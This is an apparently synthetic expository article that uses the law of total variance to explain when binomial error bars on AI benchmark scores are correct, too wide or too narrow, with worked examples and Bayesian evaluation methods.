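# Sampling noise and variation in the underlying success rate: splitting the variance of AI benchmark scores

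## What is random in a benchmark score, and how does the law of total variance split it?

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do and compare it with other models. On many benchmarks an answer counts as either right or wrong, and the score is the share of right answers. Developers usually publish it as a single number, such as 83%, sometimes with an error bar. Yet the same model can score differently when someone repeats the test. Part of the difference is luck, because a model with a 70% chance of getting a question right will sometimes get it wrong. The rest arises because that chance changes from one question to the next, with the wording of the prompt, or when the developer retrains the model. The law of total variance, a standard theorem of probability, exactly separates the variance due to luck from the variance due to changes in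 the chance of success.

### Why a model answers the same question differently

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) assembles 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models tried every task six times, and another model graded each answer as right or wrong. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The tasks come in families of four close variants, and the paper also estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant four times. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

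Even that figure is higher than chance alone would produce. If every answer independently had the same 97% chance of being right, 16 right answers in a row would occur about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The failures must therefore cluster on certain tasks, where the chance of success is well below 97%, while on most others it is close to 100%.

A language model has a chance of success on a question, rather than a fixed outcome, because of how it generates text. It writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A program called the decoder then picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service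 system has four possible next steps. At temperature 1, looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and refusing the request 0.019. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. The model computes the probabilities for each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already picked, so one different pick early on can lead to a different final answer.

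A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. Computers round when they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a server may add in a different order when it processes several requests together than when it processes one alone. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the variation at temperature zero to this effect, since a small rounding difference can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns users that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. According to Real Python, a site for programmers, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

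The decoder's random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so anyone who controls its starting value (the seed), the input and the numerical conditions can reproduce an answer token for token. Reproducing an answer doesn't show how often the model would have succeeded with other seeds.

### From one answer to an error bar

The success rate, p, is the probability that a model answers correctly under stated conditions, for one question or averaged over a set of questions. It can't be observed directly, so Kelly and colleagues estimate it for each task as the share of correct answers among six attempts. Five correct answers give an estimate of 0.83, but the true rate could easily be 0.7 or 0.95. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) writes the score on a question as the model's mean score over infinitely many attempts plus a random remainder that averages zero.

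Variance measures how widely a random quantity spreads around its mean. For a quantity X with mean E[X] it is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²] = E[X²] − E[X]².

Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as X, which for a benchmark score means percentage points.

Let X be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its mean is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, X² is the same as X, so E[X²] is also p, and

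Var(X) = p − p² = p(1−p).

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the outcome is certain. Now let the model give n answers, all with the same success rate p and each independent of the others. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of right answers has variance np(1−p). This is the variance of the binomial distribution, and Soch (2022), in *Variance of the binomial distribution*, derives it in the same way. The score S is the number of right answers divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

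Var(S) = p(1−p)/n.

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation that the score would show over repeated measurements. Evaluators do not know p, so they substitute the observed score s and estimate the standard error as √(s(1−s)/n), which is the binomial error bar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, on which a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

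Averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, or from about 42% to 58% in the HumanEval example. The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. If evaluators repeated the measurement many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The binomial version is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, it gives a model that answers all of 20 questions correctly an error bar of zero, even though 20 correct answers can't establish that the model's true success rate is exactly 100%.

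So far, a "repetition" has meant that the model answers again with p unchanged. If p can change between repetitions, the calculation needs another term.

### The law of total variance

Write the success rate as a capital P, since it may now itself be random, and let S be the score as before. For any given value of P the score has a mean, E[S|P], and a variance, Var(S|P). The law of total variance states that

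Var(S) = E[Var(S|P)] + Var(E[S|P]).

The proof needs little beyond the definition of variance; the version here condenses the one that Soch (2021), in *Law of total variance*, sets out line by line. Let M stand for E[S|P] and V for Var(S|P). Both depend on P, so both are random. For a fixed P, the definition of variance gives V = E[S²|P] − M², or

E[S²|P] = V + M².

Now average both sides over P. The average of the conditional averages is the overall average (a rule known as the law of total expectation), so

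E[S²] = E[V] + E[M²].

By the same rule E[S] = E[M]. Subtracting E[S]² on the left and the equal quantity E[M]² on the right gives

E[S²] − E[S]² = E[V] + (E[M²] − E[M]²).

The left side is Var(S) and the bracket is Var(M), which completes the proof. The proof assumes only that S has a finite variance, which is always true of a score between 0 and 1. It doesn't require a normal distribution or a large number of questions.

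For a benchmark score, E[Var(S|P)] is the within-rate variance. It answers the question of how much the score would vary through luck alone with the success rate held fixed, averaged over the rates that can occur. The other term, Var(E[S|P]), is the variance that comes from changes in the rate. A model with success rate P scores P on average, so E[S|P] is simply P and the term reduces to Var(P). If all n answers in a run have the same rate P, and are independent once P is fixed, the binomial formula supplies the within-rate variance, and the law becomes

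Var(S) = E[P(1−P)]/n + Var(P).

Suppose that a run's success rate is either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal chance, and applies to all 100 questions. Perhaps the evaluator tosses a coin to choose between two prompt templates, and the model does worse with one of them. P(1−P) is 0.24 at a rate of 0.4 and 0.16 at a rate of 0.8, so its average is 0.20. Dividing by 100 gives a within-rate variance of 0.002. Both possible rates are 0.2 away from the mean rate of 0.6, so Var(P) is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance is 0.042, and its square root is 0.205, so the score has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points over many runs.

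An evaluator who knew only the mean rate of 0.6 and applied the binomial formula to it would get a standard deviation of the square root of 0.24/100, or 4.9 points, less than a quarter of the true figure. A single run would not reveal the error. If the rate in that run is 0.4, the score lands near 40%, with a confidence interval from about 30% to 50%. If the rate is 0.8, the score lands near 80%, with an interval from about 72% to 88%. Each interval is reasonable for its own run, but neither includes the mean of 60%. A longer benchmark would not help, because every question in a run still has the same rate. With 10,000 questions, the binomial figure shrinks to half a point, while the standard deviation over runs stays at 20 points.

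### What counts as a draw

In that example, a coin toss determined the success rate. More generally, a draw is one random selection of whatever determines the success rate. The most familiar example is the question. Miller assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, so selecting a question also selects a success rate.

He uses this picture to argue against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. If success rates on true-or-false questions at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then for a single answer to a randomly picked question, the mean of P(1−P) is 1/6 and Var(P) is 1/12, which add up to 1/4. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so every success rate becomes either 0 or 1. The mean of P(1−P) falls to 0, but Var(P) rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. This makes scores harder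 to steady, because asking each question several times averages out the luck in individual answers but not the differences between questions. Lowering the temperature can also change the mean. If success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 at temperature 1, their average rises from 2/3 to 3/4 at temperature 0.

Whether the questions count as a random sample depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. When the evaluator wants the first, the questions stay fixed and only the model's answers vary between repetitions. Measuring the second means treating each repetition as a new selection of questions too, so differences in success rate between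 questions add to the error.

Several other things can help determine the success rate. Training involves random choices, so retraining a model with a different seed produces a somewhat different model. The evaluator picks one prompt out of many that would have served equally well. A human or machine judge decides which answers pass. The serving hardware and software, and the way the server groups requests, can alter the token probabilities. For systems that use tools, Hydari and Iqbal add the state of the databases and web pages they consult.

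One can extend the law to several draws by applying it again to the variance of the success rate. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions and changes to the prompt. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer then has three parts: the variance between questions, the average variance between versions of the prompt for the same question, and the average variance between repeated answers to the same version.

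Some conditions that affect the success rate can be fixed rather than drawn at random. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats questions, prompt variants and repeated answers as random, and the temperature, the model and the scoring method as fixed choices, whose influence evaluators should report separately. Another evaluator might reasonably pick the judge at random from a pool and count it among the draws. The theorem holds either way, but the value of Var(P) differs. Anyone reporting that value has to state which draws P varies over, and whether each question gets its own draw or all the questions in a run share one. If each question gets its own, high and low rates partly cancel in the average.

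## When does a binomial error bar already include variation in the success rate?

The binomial error bar, √(s(1−s)/n), depends only on the score s and the number of answers n. The true standard error also depends on what changes when someone repeats the measurement. For a model that answers each of 500 benchmark questions once, with an average success rate of 60%, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. This is correct if every repetition uses new questions, too large if every repetition uses the same 500 questions, and too small if something that affects the whole run, such as the prompt template, changes each time.

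In the formulas below, m is the mean success rate and n is the number of questions. The model answers each question once unless stated otherwise.

### New questions each time

Suppose that for every repetition the evaluator picks n new questions independently from a very large pool. Half the questions are hard, and the model has a success rate of 0.3 on them. The other half are easy, with a success rate of 0.9. The chance of a right answer to a randomly picked question is then the average of the two, 0.6. Someone who sees only whether each answer was right couldn't tell this pool from one in which every question had a success rate of 0.6. An answer that is right with probability m, and wrong otherwise, has variance m(1−m), however that probability came about.

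The law of total variance gives the same answer. For a single answer to a randomly picked question,

E[p(1−p)] + Var(p) = (m − E[p²]) + (E[p²] − m²) = m(1−m).

In the example, p(1−p) is 0.21 for the hard questions and 0.09 for the easy ones, which averages 0.15. Both rates lie 0.3 from the mean, so Var(p) is 0.09. The sum is 0.24, or 0.6 × 0.4. Because the evaluator picks the questions independently, the variance of the score is the variance of one answer divided by n:

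Var(S) = (E[p(1−p)] + Var(p))/n = m(1−m)/n.

The right-hand side is the ordinary binomial variance, so the binomial error bar already includes the between-question variance, although its formula has no separate term for it. Widening the error bar further to account for differences in question difficulty would count them twice.

Miller splits the variance of the benchmark score the same way, writing it as (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where x is the success rate on a question and σ² is the variance due to chance in the answer. In his example with evenly spread success rates, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Their sum is 1/4, which matches the identity because m(1−m) is also 1/4 when the mean m is 0.5.

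The split matters because an evaluator can reduce the two terms in different ways. Adding questions reduces both, while asking each question K times only divides E[σ²] by K. With evenly spread success rates, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. If the answer to a question is a single token, the evaluator can get the full two-thirds reduction by using the model's probability for the correct token as the score. With these methods the question scores are no longer just zeros and ones, so Miller computes the standard error from their spread instead of from the binomial formula.

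The same identity explains Miller's warning about temperature. With one answer per question, the two terms always add up to m(1−m), so a lower temperature that leaves m unchanged can only move variance from one term to the other. In his second example, where the rates range from 1/3 to 1, the between-question variance rises about fivefold at temperature zero, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total falls from 2/9 to 3/16, but only because the mean rate has risen, so the slightly narrower error bar is around a different quantity. Miller advises changing the temperature only to study the model at the new temperature.

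The identity holds only for right-or-wrong scoring. When a benchmark gives partial credit, the variance of a single score is smaller than m(1−m), and the binomial bar is too wide. Miller notes that the technical report on the Llama 3 models used the binomial formula for such scores. The calculation also requires independently picked questions, which a benchmark doesn't have when several of its questions are about the same passage.

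### The same questions again

Now let the evaluator keep the questions and have the model answer them again. The success rates p₁, …, pₙ stay as they were, and only the answers vary. Their variances add up, so

Var(S) = [p₁(1−p₁) + … + pₙ(1−pₙ)]/n² = E[p(1−p)]/n = m(1−m)/n − Var(p)/n,

where the mean and the variance now run over exactly these n questions. The binomial bar is too wide by the between-question term. With 250 hard and 250 easy questions, the true standard error is the square root of 0.15/500, or 1.7 points, against a binomial 2.2.

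The binomial formula gives too wide an error bar for repeated runs on the same questions because it includes variation from the choice of questions. A new sample from the pool might contain 270 easy questions and 230 hard ones, which would raise the score, but a repeated run always has 250 of each.

Yule (1927), in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, worked this out for a set of badly made dice, each with its own bias that stays the same from throw to throw. If the chances of success range evenly from 0 to 1, the proportion of successes among n dice has a standard deviation of 0.408/√n instead of the binomial 0.5/√n. (The square of 0.408 is 1/6, the within-rate variance in Miller's example.) In Yule's limiting case, half the dice always succeed and half always fail, so the total never varies. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures,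 with application to LLM evaluation*, uses the same extreme case for language models. A benchmark comes close to this case when a model solves most of its problems either nearly always or nearly never.

The correction can also be very small. In Yule's example, the overall death rate is 18 per thousand, but the rate ranges from about 150 per thousand in infancy to between 2 and 4 in childhood. Allowing for these differences reduced the standard deviation only from 133/√n to 130/√n per thousand. When nearly all the rates are close to zero, Var(p) is small compared with m(1−m). The correction is large for benchmarks where very high and very low success rates combine to give an average near the middle.

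The same score estimates two quantities that NIST distinguishes, and each has its own legitimate standard error. The fixed-question target is the model's average success rate on the benchmark's own questions, and the new-question target is its average on the wider population of questions.

Ye recommends the fixed-question target for reporting results on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection such as an item bank. The new-question target suits claims about a population of tasks that the problems represent, such as the claim that a training method has narrowed the range of problems a model can solve. Miller prefers the new-question target because it describes the underlying skill a benchmark is supposed to measure, rather than success on a particular list of questions.

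Evaluators rarely pick questions at random from a defined population, which is a problem for the new-question target. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 of the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. They acknowledge that these problems are a complete set from one period rather than a random sample, call it an idealisation to treat them as drawn from a population, and report results for both targets. This seems the right approach. The formula for new questions allows for luck in picking them, but not for a systematic difference between recent LeetCode problems and the programming tasks that a reader may care about.

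The binomial bar is conservative for the fixed-question target. In the example with 250 hard and 250 easy questions, a nominal 95% interval would cover the target about 99% of the time. Because the interval is wider than it needs to be, an evaluator may miss a real difference between two models on that benchmark.

Adding two models' binomial variances overstates the error in the difference between their scores, even under the new-question target, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Miller considers two models whose success rates both range evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If each model answers every question once, the binomial variances add up to 1/2 divided by n, the number of questions. This gives a standard error of 3.2 points on 500 questions. Subtracting twice the covariance of 1/24 accounts for the shared difficulty,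 which cancels in the difference. This reduces the 1/2 to 5/12 and the standard error to 2.9 points. The fixed-question target excludes all the between-question variance, which leaves 1/6 for each model, or 1/3 in total, and a standard error of 2.6 points.

### One rate for the whole run

A prompt template or a training run affects all the questions at once. In the simplest version, as in the coin toss between two templates, every question in a run has the same success rate P, and the variance of the score is E[P(1−P)]/n + Var(P). Since E[P(1−P)] equals m(1−m) − Var(P), this becomes

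Var(S) = m(1−m)/n + (1 − 1/n)Var(P).

The binomial error bar covers only m(1−m)/n. It leaves out almost all of Var(P), and the omitted part does not shrink as the evaluator adds questions. With a single question, it omits nothing, because drawing one rate for all the questions is then the same as drawing a new rate for each question.

Suppose the success rate P has mean m = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, so that Var(P) is 0.0004. With 500 questions, the binomial variance is 0.00048 and the total variance is about 0.00088, so the standard error is 3.0 points rather than the 2.2 points given by the binomial part alone. With 10,000 questions, the binomial variance falls to 0.000024, but the total is still 0.000424. The standard error is then 2.1 points, while the binomial part alone would give 0.5.

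The binomial interval's coverage gets worse as the benchmark grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval contains the long-run mean about 85% of the time with 500 questions and only about 36% of the time with 10,000. The long-run mean is the model's average over all the conditions that might have applied. For someone who cares only about the template actually used, P is fixed and the binomial error bar works well.

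Yule gives an example with a very large n. Between 1855 and 1874, the yearly death rate in England and Wales, with a population of roughly 21 million, averaged about 22 per thousand, with a standard deviation of 0.86. If each person had died or survived independently, with the same chance every year, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.03 per thousand, one twenty-seventh of the actual figure. Almost all the variation therefore came from changes in the underlying death rate.

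### Correlated answers and the effective number of questions

Answers that share a rate are correlated over repeated runs. A right answer to question 1 makes it a little more likely that the run has a high P, and hence that the answer to question 2 is right as well. The probability that both are right is E[P²], so their covariance is E[P²] − m², which is Var(P). Dividing by the variance of one answer gives the intraclass correlation,

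r = Var(P)/(m(1−m)),

and the variance of the score becomes

Var(S) = [m(1−m)/n] × [1 + (n−1)r].

Survey statisticians call the inflation factor, 1 + (n−1)r, the design effect. Yule derives it by adding up the variances of the n results and the covariances of all their pairs. A weak correlation can have a large effect because there are so many pairs. In the example, r is 0.0004/0.24, or 1/600, which is too small to notice between any two questions. But 500 questions form 124,750 pairs, and the variance is 1.83 times the binomial value, rising to 17.7 times with 10,000 questions.

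Dividing n by the inflation factor gives the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent answers that would produce the same standard error.

| Questions | Binomial standard error (points) | True standard error (points) | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 86 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 273 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 462 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 566 |

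With a single template, the effective number of questions never exceeds 1/r, which is 600 here, however long the benchmark is. An evaluator with 10,000 questions would get a much smaller standard error by using 20 independently chosen templates, each for a different 500 questions. Each block of 500 would count as 273 independent questions, giving an effective total of about 5,460 and a standard error of 0.7 points.

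These formulas use only the mean and variance of P. Calculating the probability of a particular score also requires the shape of P's distribution, and the usual choice is the beta distribution. This flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is m = a/(a+b) and its variance is m(1−m)/(a+b+1). If a run's rate comes from a beta distribution and all n answers then use that rate, the number of right answers follows a beta-binomial distribution with an intraclass correlation of 1/(a+b+1). A mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 2 points corresponds to a = 359.4 and b = 239.6. The larger a+b is, the closer the beta-binomial comes to a binomial.

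Statisticians often use the beta-binomial for overdispersed counts, which vary more than a binomial distribution with one fixed rate allows. The overdispersion arises because the answers in each count share a rate, not just because rates vary. If each question had its own rate, drawn independently from the same beta distribution, and the model answered each question once, the number of right answers would be exactly binomial.

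Repeated answers to one question also share a success rate, so treating them as answers to separate questions is a mistake. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each model answered 99 problems five times under a given prompt, giving 495 answers. The median intraclass correlation between answers to the same problem was 0.744, so the inflation factor for groups of five is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4. A binomial interval based on 495 independent answers should therefore be about half as wide as it needs to be for the new-question target. When the researchers resampled their data, the correct interval was a median 2.05 times as wide as the binomial one. For the fixed-question target, the binomial interval was a median 1.96 times as wide as the correct one, because it included stable differences between problems as noise.

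Groups of related questions are an intermediate case between independent questions and a success rate shared by the whole run. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points on it when he treated all the questions as independent and 1.62 points when he allowed for the groups. The variance is about 3.5 times as large, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.28 within a group and an effective sample size of about 700 questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. In these benchmarks, adding new problems or passages does reduce the extra variance, because each group gets its own draw of the success rate.

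### Why changes to individual questions average out

A change can flip many answers without moving the score much. Suppose a model at temperature zero gets 300 of 500 questions right, and the evaluator then rewords every question separately. Each right answer has a one-in-six chance of becoming wrong, and each wrong answer has a one-in-four chance of becoming right, all independently. About 100 answers flip, on average 50 in each direction. The gains and losses largely cancel, so the change in the score has a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. With 10,000 questions and the same flip rates, about 2,000 answers flip, but the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points.

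A rewording could instead turn 10 of the 500 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. It would flip a tenth as many answers but lower the score by 2 points. At the same rate on 10,000 questions, it would turn 200 answers wrong and again lower the score by 2 points.

When the target is the score on new questions, the binomial error bar already includes the variation from independent rewordings. We can treat each question and its wording as a single draw with its own success rate, so the identity for the pool of hard and easy questions still applies.

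A prompt template is the same for all questions, but its effect can differ from question to question. A new template might raise the success rate by 15 points on one question, lower it by 12 on another, and raise it by 1 on average. Over a long benchmark, the question-specific effects average out and only the common shift remains. With new questions and a new template each time, the formula for a shared rate still holds if Var(P) is the variance of the average success rate from one template to another, called the shared-condition variance. Counting how many answers change between two templates is therefore a poor way to estimate this variance.

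### Lexis and the dispersion of repeated samples

Wilhelm Lexis, a German economist and statistician, distinguished similar cases in work published between 1876 and 1879. According to MacTutor's *Wilhelm Lexis*, he was dissatisfied with statisticians such as Adolphe Quetelet, who assumed with little support that social data came from one unchanging distribution. Lexis tested this assumption with a ratio that compares the variation between samples with the variation a constant probability would produce.

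Heiss (1968), in *Lexis, Wilhelm*, explains the three possible results using balls drawn from urns. If all the balls come from the same urn, the samples form a Bernoulli series and the ratio is about 1. If each sample comes from a different urn, the samples form a Lexis series and vary more than binomial ones. This corresponds to benchmark runs that each have their own shared success rate. In a Poisson series, the urn changes from ball to ball, but the first ball of every sample comes from one urn, the second ball from another, and so on. The samples then vary less than binomial ones. This case is routine for benchmarks, because it occurs whenever someone reruns the same questions. Heiss calls it much less realistic than the other two, which may be fair for social statistics.

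A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the success rate is constant. New questions with widely different rates also give a ratio of 1, as long as the evaluator picks them independently. Yule also points out that a positive correlation between results may hide the effect of differing chances within each sample. This could easily happen on a benchmark. Suppose each repetition of the earlier test, with the same 250 hard and 250 easy questions, uses a new prompt template that shifts all the success rates together. A shift with a standard deviation of 1.3 points adds as much variance as keeping the questions fixed removes. The scores then vary as much as the binomial formula predicts, although both of its assumptions are wrong. An evaluator needs repeated answers to the same questions under several templates to separate the two effects.

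The table shows the three basic cases, with standard errors for 500 questions and a mean success rate of 0.6. The binomial standard error is 2.2 points in every row.

| What changes between repetitions | Variance of the score | Binomial error bar | True standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions, each with its own success rate | (E[p(1−p)] + Var(p))/n = m(1−m)/n | Correct, because it contains both terms | 2.2 points |
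| Only the answers, with the same questions | E[p(1−p)]/n = m(1−m)/n − Var(p)/n | Too wide by the between-question term | 1.7 points, if half the rates are 0.3 and half 0.9 |
| One success rate for the whole run | m(1−m)/n + (1 − 1/n)Var(P) | Too narrow, and more questions do not close the gap | 3.0 points, if the shared rate has a standard deviation of 2 points |

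## Is not knowing the success rate the same as the success rate varying?

The calculations so far treated the success rates as known. A real evaluator has only the answers, and so is uncertain about the success rate even when it never changes. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.6 under a fixed prompt template. After 100 answers, an evaluator can only place the rate between about 0.5 and 0.7. After a million, they would know it to within a tenth of a percentage point. In the coin toss between two templates, the rate is 0.4 in some runs and 0.8 in others. Someone who knew both rates exactly would still see the score change by about 40 points between runs that used different templates.

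People call both situations "uncertainty in the underlying success rate", and a statistician may describe either with a probability distribution for p. For the fixed template, the distribution describes the evaluator's knowledge, and it narrows as the evaluator collects more answers. For the coin toss, it describes how the test works, and more runs only help the evaluator estimate its shape more precisely.

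### Counting one error twice

An evaluator who sees 60 right answers out of 100 might calculate a binomial error bar of 4.9 points, which covers luck if the model's success rate is 0.6. Because the estimate of that rate is itself uncertain by 4.9 points, the evaluator might then combine the two to get √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points.

This is a mistake because there is only one error, the difference s − p between the score and the success rate. The distance between them is the same whether the evaluator asks before the test how far the score will be from the rate, or asks afterward how far the rate is from the known score. The widened 95% interval would run from 46% to 74% instead of 50% to 70%, and intervals built this way would contain the true rate about 99.4% of the time.

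The worry has some basis, because the binomial formula uses s in place of the unknown p. The correct standard error is 5.0 points if p is 0.5 and 4.6 points if p is 0.7. This substitution hardly matters for a score this far from 0% or 100%.

A Bayesian calculation reaches nearly the same error bar by another route. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the evaluator believed about p beforehand, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. A flat prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The probability of 60 right and 40 wrong answers is proportional to p⁶⁰(1−p)⁴⁰, and with a flat prior the posterior has the same shape. Since the density of a beta distribution with parameters a and b is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1−p)ᵇ⁻¹, the posterior is Beta(61, 41). Its mean is 61/102, or 0.598, and its variance is

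61 × 41/(102² × 103) = 0.00233,

which gives a standard deviation of 4.8 points. There is no luck left to add, because luck in the 100 answers is the reason the evaluator is still unsure of p.

The earlier beta distribution, Beta(359.4, 239.6), described a success rate that changes from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its parameters stay the same however many answers the evaluator collects, whereas the posterior's parameters grow with the number of answers. With 600 right answers out of 1,000, the posterior would be Beta(601, 401), and its standard deviation would fall to 1.5 points.

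### Predicting the next score

The figure of 6.9 points is the right answer to a different question: how far might the next score be from this one? Suppose a colleague tests the same model on 100 new questions of the same kind. The colleague's score depends on the success rate, which the first test measured imperfectly, and on fresh luck. The law of total variance combines them, with the posterior as the distribution of p:

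E[p(1−p)]/100 + Var(p) = 0.00238 + 0.00233 = 0.00471.

The predicted number of right answers follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of the predicted score is 6.9 points. A larger second test would reduce only the luck term. With 10,000 new questions, the standard deviation would still be 4.9 points because the first test had only 100 questions.

A confidence interval for the success rate is therefore too narrow to forecast the next score. About one repeat score in six would fall outside the original 95% interval even if the model and the test stayed the same.

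This calculation treats all questions as having the same success rate, but it also works when the rates differ, provided that both tests draw their questions independently from the same pool and the model answers each question once. Other kinds of repeat give a different standard deviation. If two runs use the same 100 questions, half with a success rate of 0.3 and half with 0.9, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If every run has new questions and its own randomly chosen template, and the template shifts the average rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) computes prediction intervals for the scores of six models on two spatial reasoning benchmarks. It did not examine changes to the prompt, so its intervals are forecasts for repeats with the same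 prompts.

Ignorance and variation often occur together, but more data reduces only the ignorance. In the earlier design, each of 20 templates is used for a different 500 questions, and the average rate under a template again has a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimate of the long-run mean over templates then has a standard error of 0.7 points. The score on the next 500-question run, with a new template, still has a predictive standard deviation of 3.04 points. Knowing the long-run mean exactly would lower this only to 2.97, since nearly all of it comes from the template and from luck in the new answers.

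### What a Bayesian evaluation reports

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) applies the posterior calculation to each question separately. It proposes this as a replacement for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which often gives unstable rankings of models. Suppose the model answers each of M questions N times and gets a particular question right r times. With a flat prior, the posterior for that question's success rate is Beta(r+1, N−r+1), with mean q = (r+1)/(N+2). The estimate for the benchmark is the average of the q values, and its posterior variance is the sum of q(1−q) over all questions, divided by M²(N+3).

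If a model's ordinary average score over N attempts is a, its benchmark estimate is (1 + Na)/(N + 2). When models have the same number of attempts, the estimates put them in the same order as their ordinary averages. The method adds a measure of uncertainty that, unlike the binomial error bar, remains usable when every answer is right.

Even a flat prior can strongly affect the result. Giving each of 100 questions a separate flat prior amounts to a strong belief that their average is near 50%, with a standard deviation of only 2.9 points. If the model answers each question once and gets 60 right, the formulas give an estimate of 53.3% with a posterior standard deviation of 2.4 points. The resulting 95% interval, from about 49% to 58%, excludes the observed score. From the same answers, the single-rate calculation gave an estimate of 59.8% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With 80 attempts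 per question, the number Hariri and colleagues used in their main experiments, the separate priors only move an average of 60% to 59.8%.

Even 80 attempts per question may not settle a close ranking. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. The better model ranked higher 83.7% of the time after 80 attempts per question and 94.7% after 199. They also tested 20 real models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, including AIME 2025, an American contest. On AIME 2025, counting statistically indistinguishable neighbours as tied left only 11 distinct ranks among the 20 models.

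All of this uncertainty is about the average on a fixed set of questions, because Hariri and colleagues define the true value as the average after infinitely many attempts at the same questions. Suppose the success rates on 30 questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 80 attempts at each question, the posterior standard deviation of the average is about 0.8 points. The average success rate would also vary between sets of 30 questions drawn from the same pool, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so using 0.8 points as the error for new questions would greatly understate it.

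Prompts and training runs raise the same problem. Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures uncertainty from finite samples and that the results depend on the prompts and inference settings. In the coin-toss example, a posterior over a single rate has the same weakness as the binomial error bar. With more questions, it narrows around the rate for the template used rather than the long-run mean.

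The statistical model needs another level to cover the long-run mean. At this level, each template has its own rate, drawn from a distribution with an unknown mean and spread. The model also needs data from several templates, because a single template gives no information about the spread, and the width of the posterior at this level would then come almost entirely from the prior. Adding a level can substantially increase the uncertainty while leaving rankings stable, as *Benchmarks as Random Variables* finds when it adds a parameter for overdispersion to a model of agent scores.

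Posteriors for individual questions can also be used to estimate how many tasks a system can do reliably, which the average score doesn't show. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), an AI agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions from the benchmark GAIA in a single run. After repeated attempts, the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 0.9 was 6. The two counts measure different things, since a question with a success rate of 0.6 will often be passed in a single run. Some of the gap may also come from uncertainty about the success rates that remained after the repeated attempts. Under a flat prior, even ten right answers in ten attempts leave a 31% chance that the rate is 0.9 or lower.

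Hariri and colleagues also tried using answers from an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one. In simulations, this improved the ranking when the new version had made only a few attempts. But with 16 old answers per question, the ranking became worse than with a flat prior as new attempts accumulated. Their calculation counts old answers as extra answers from the new version. The change in success rate between versions is real variation, so pooling the answers makes the posterior too narrow and centres it in the wrong place.

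### The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

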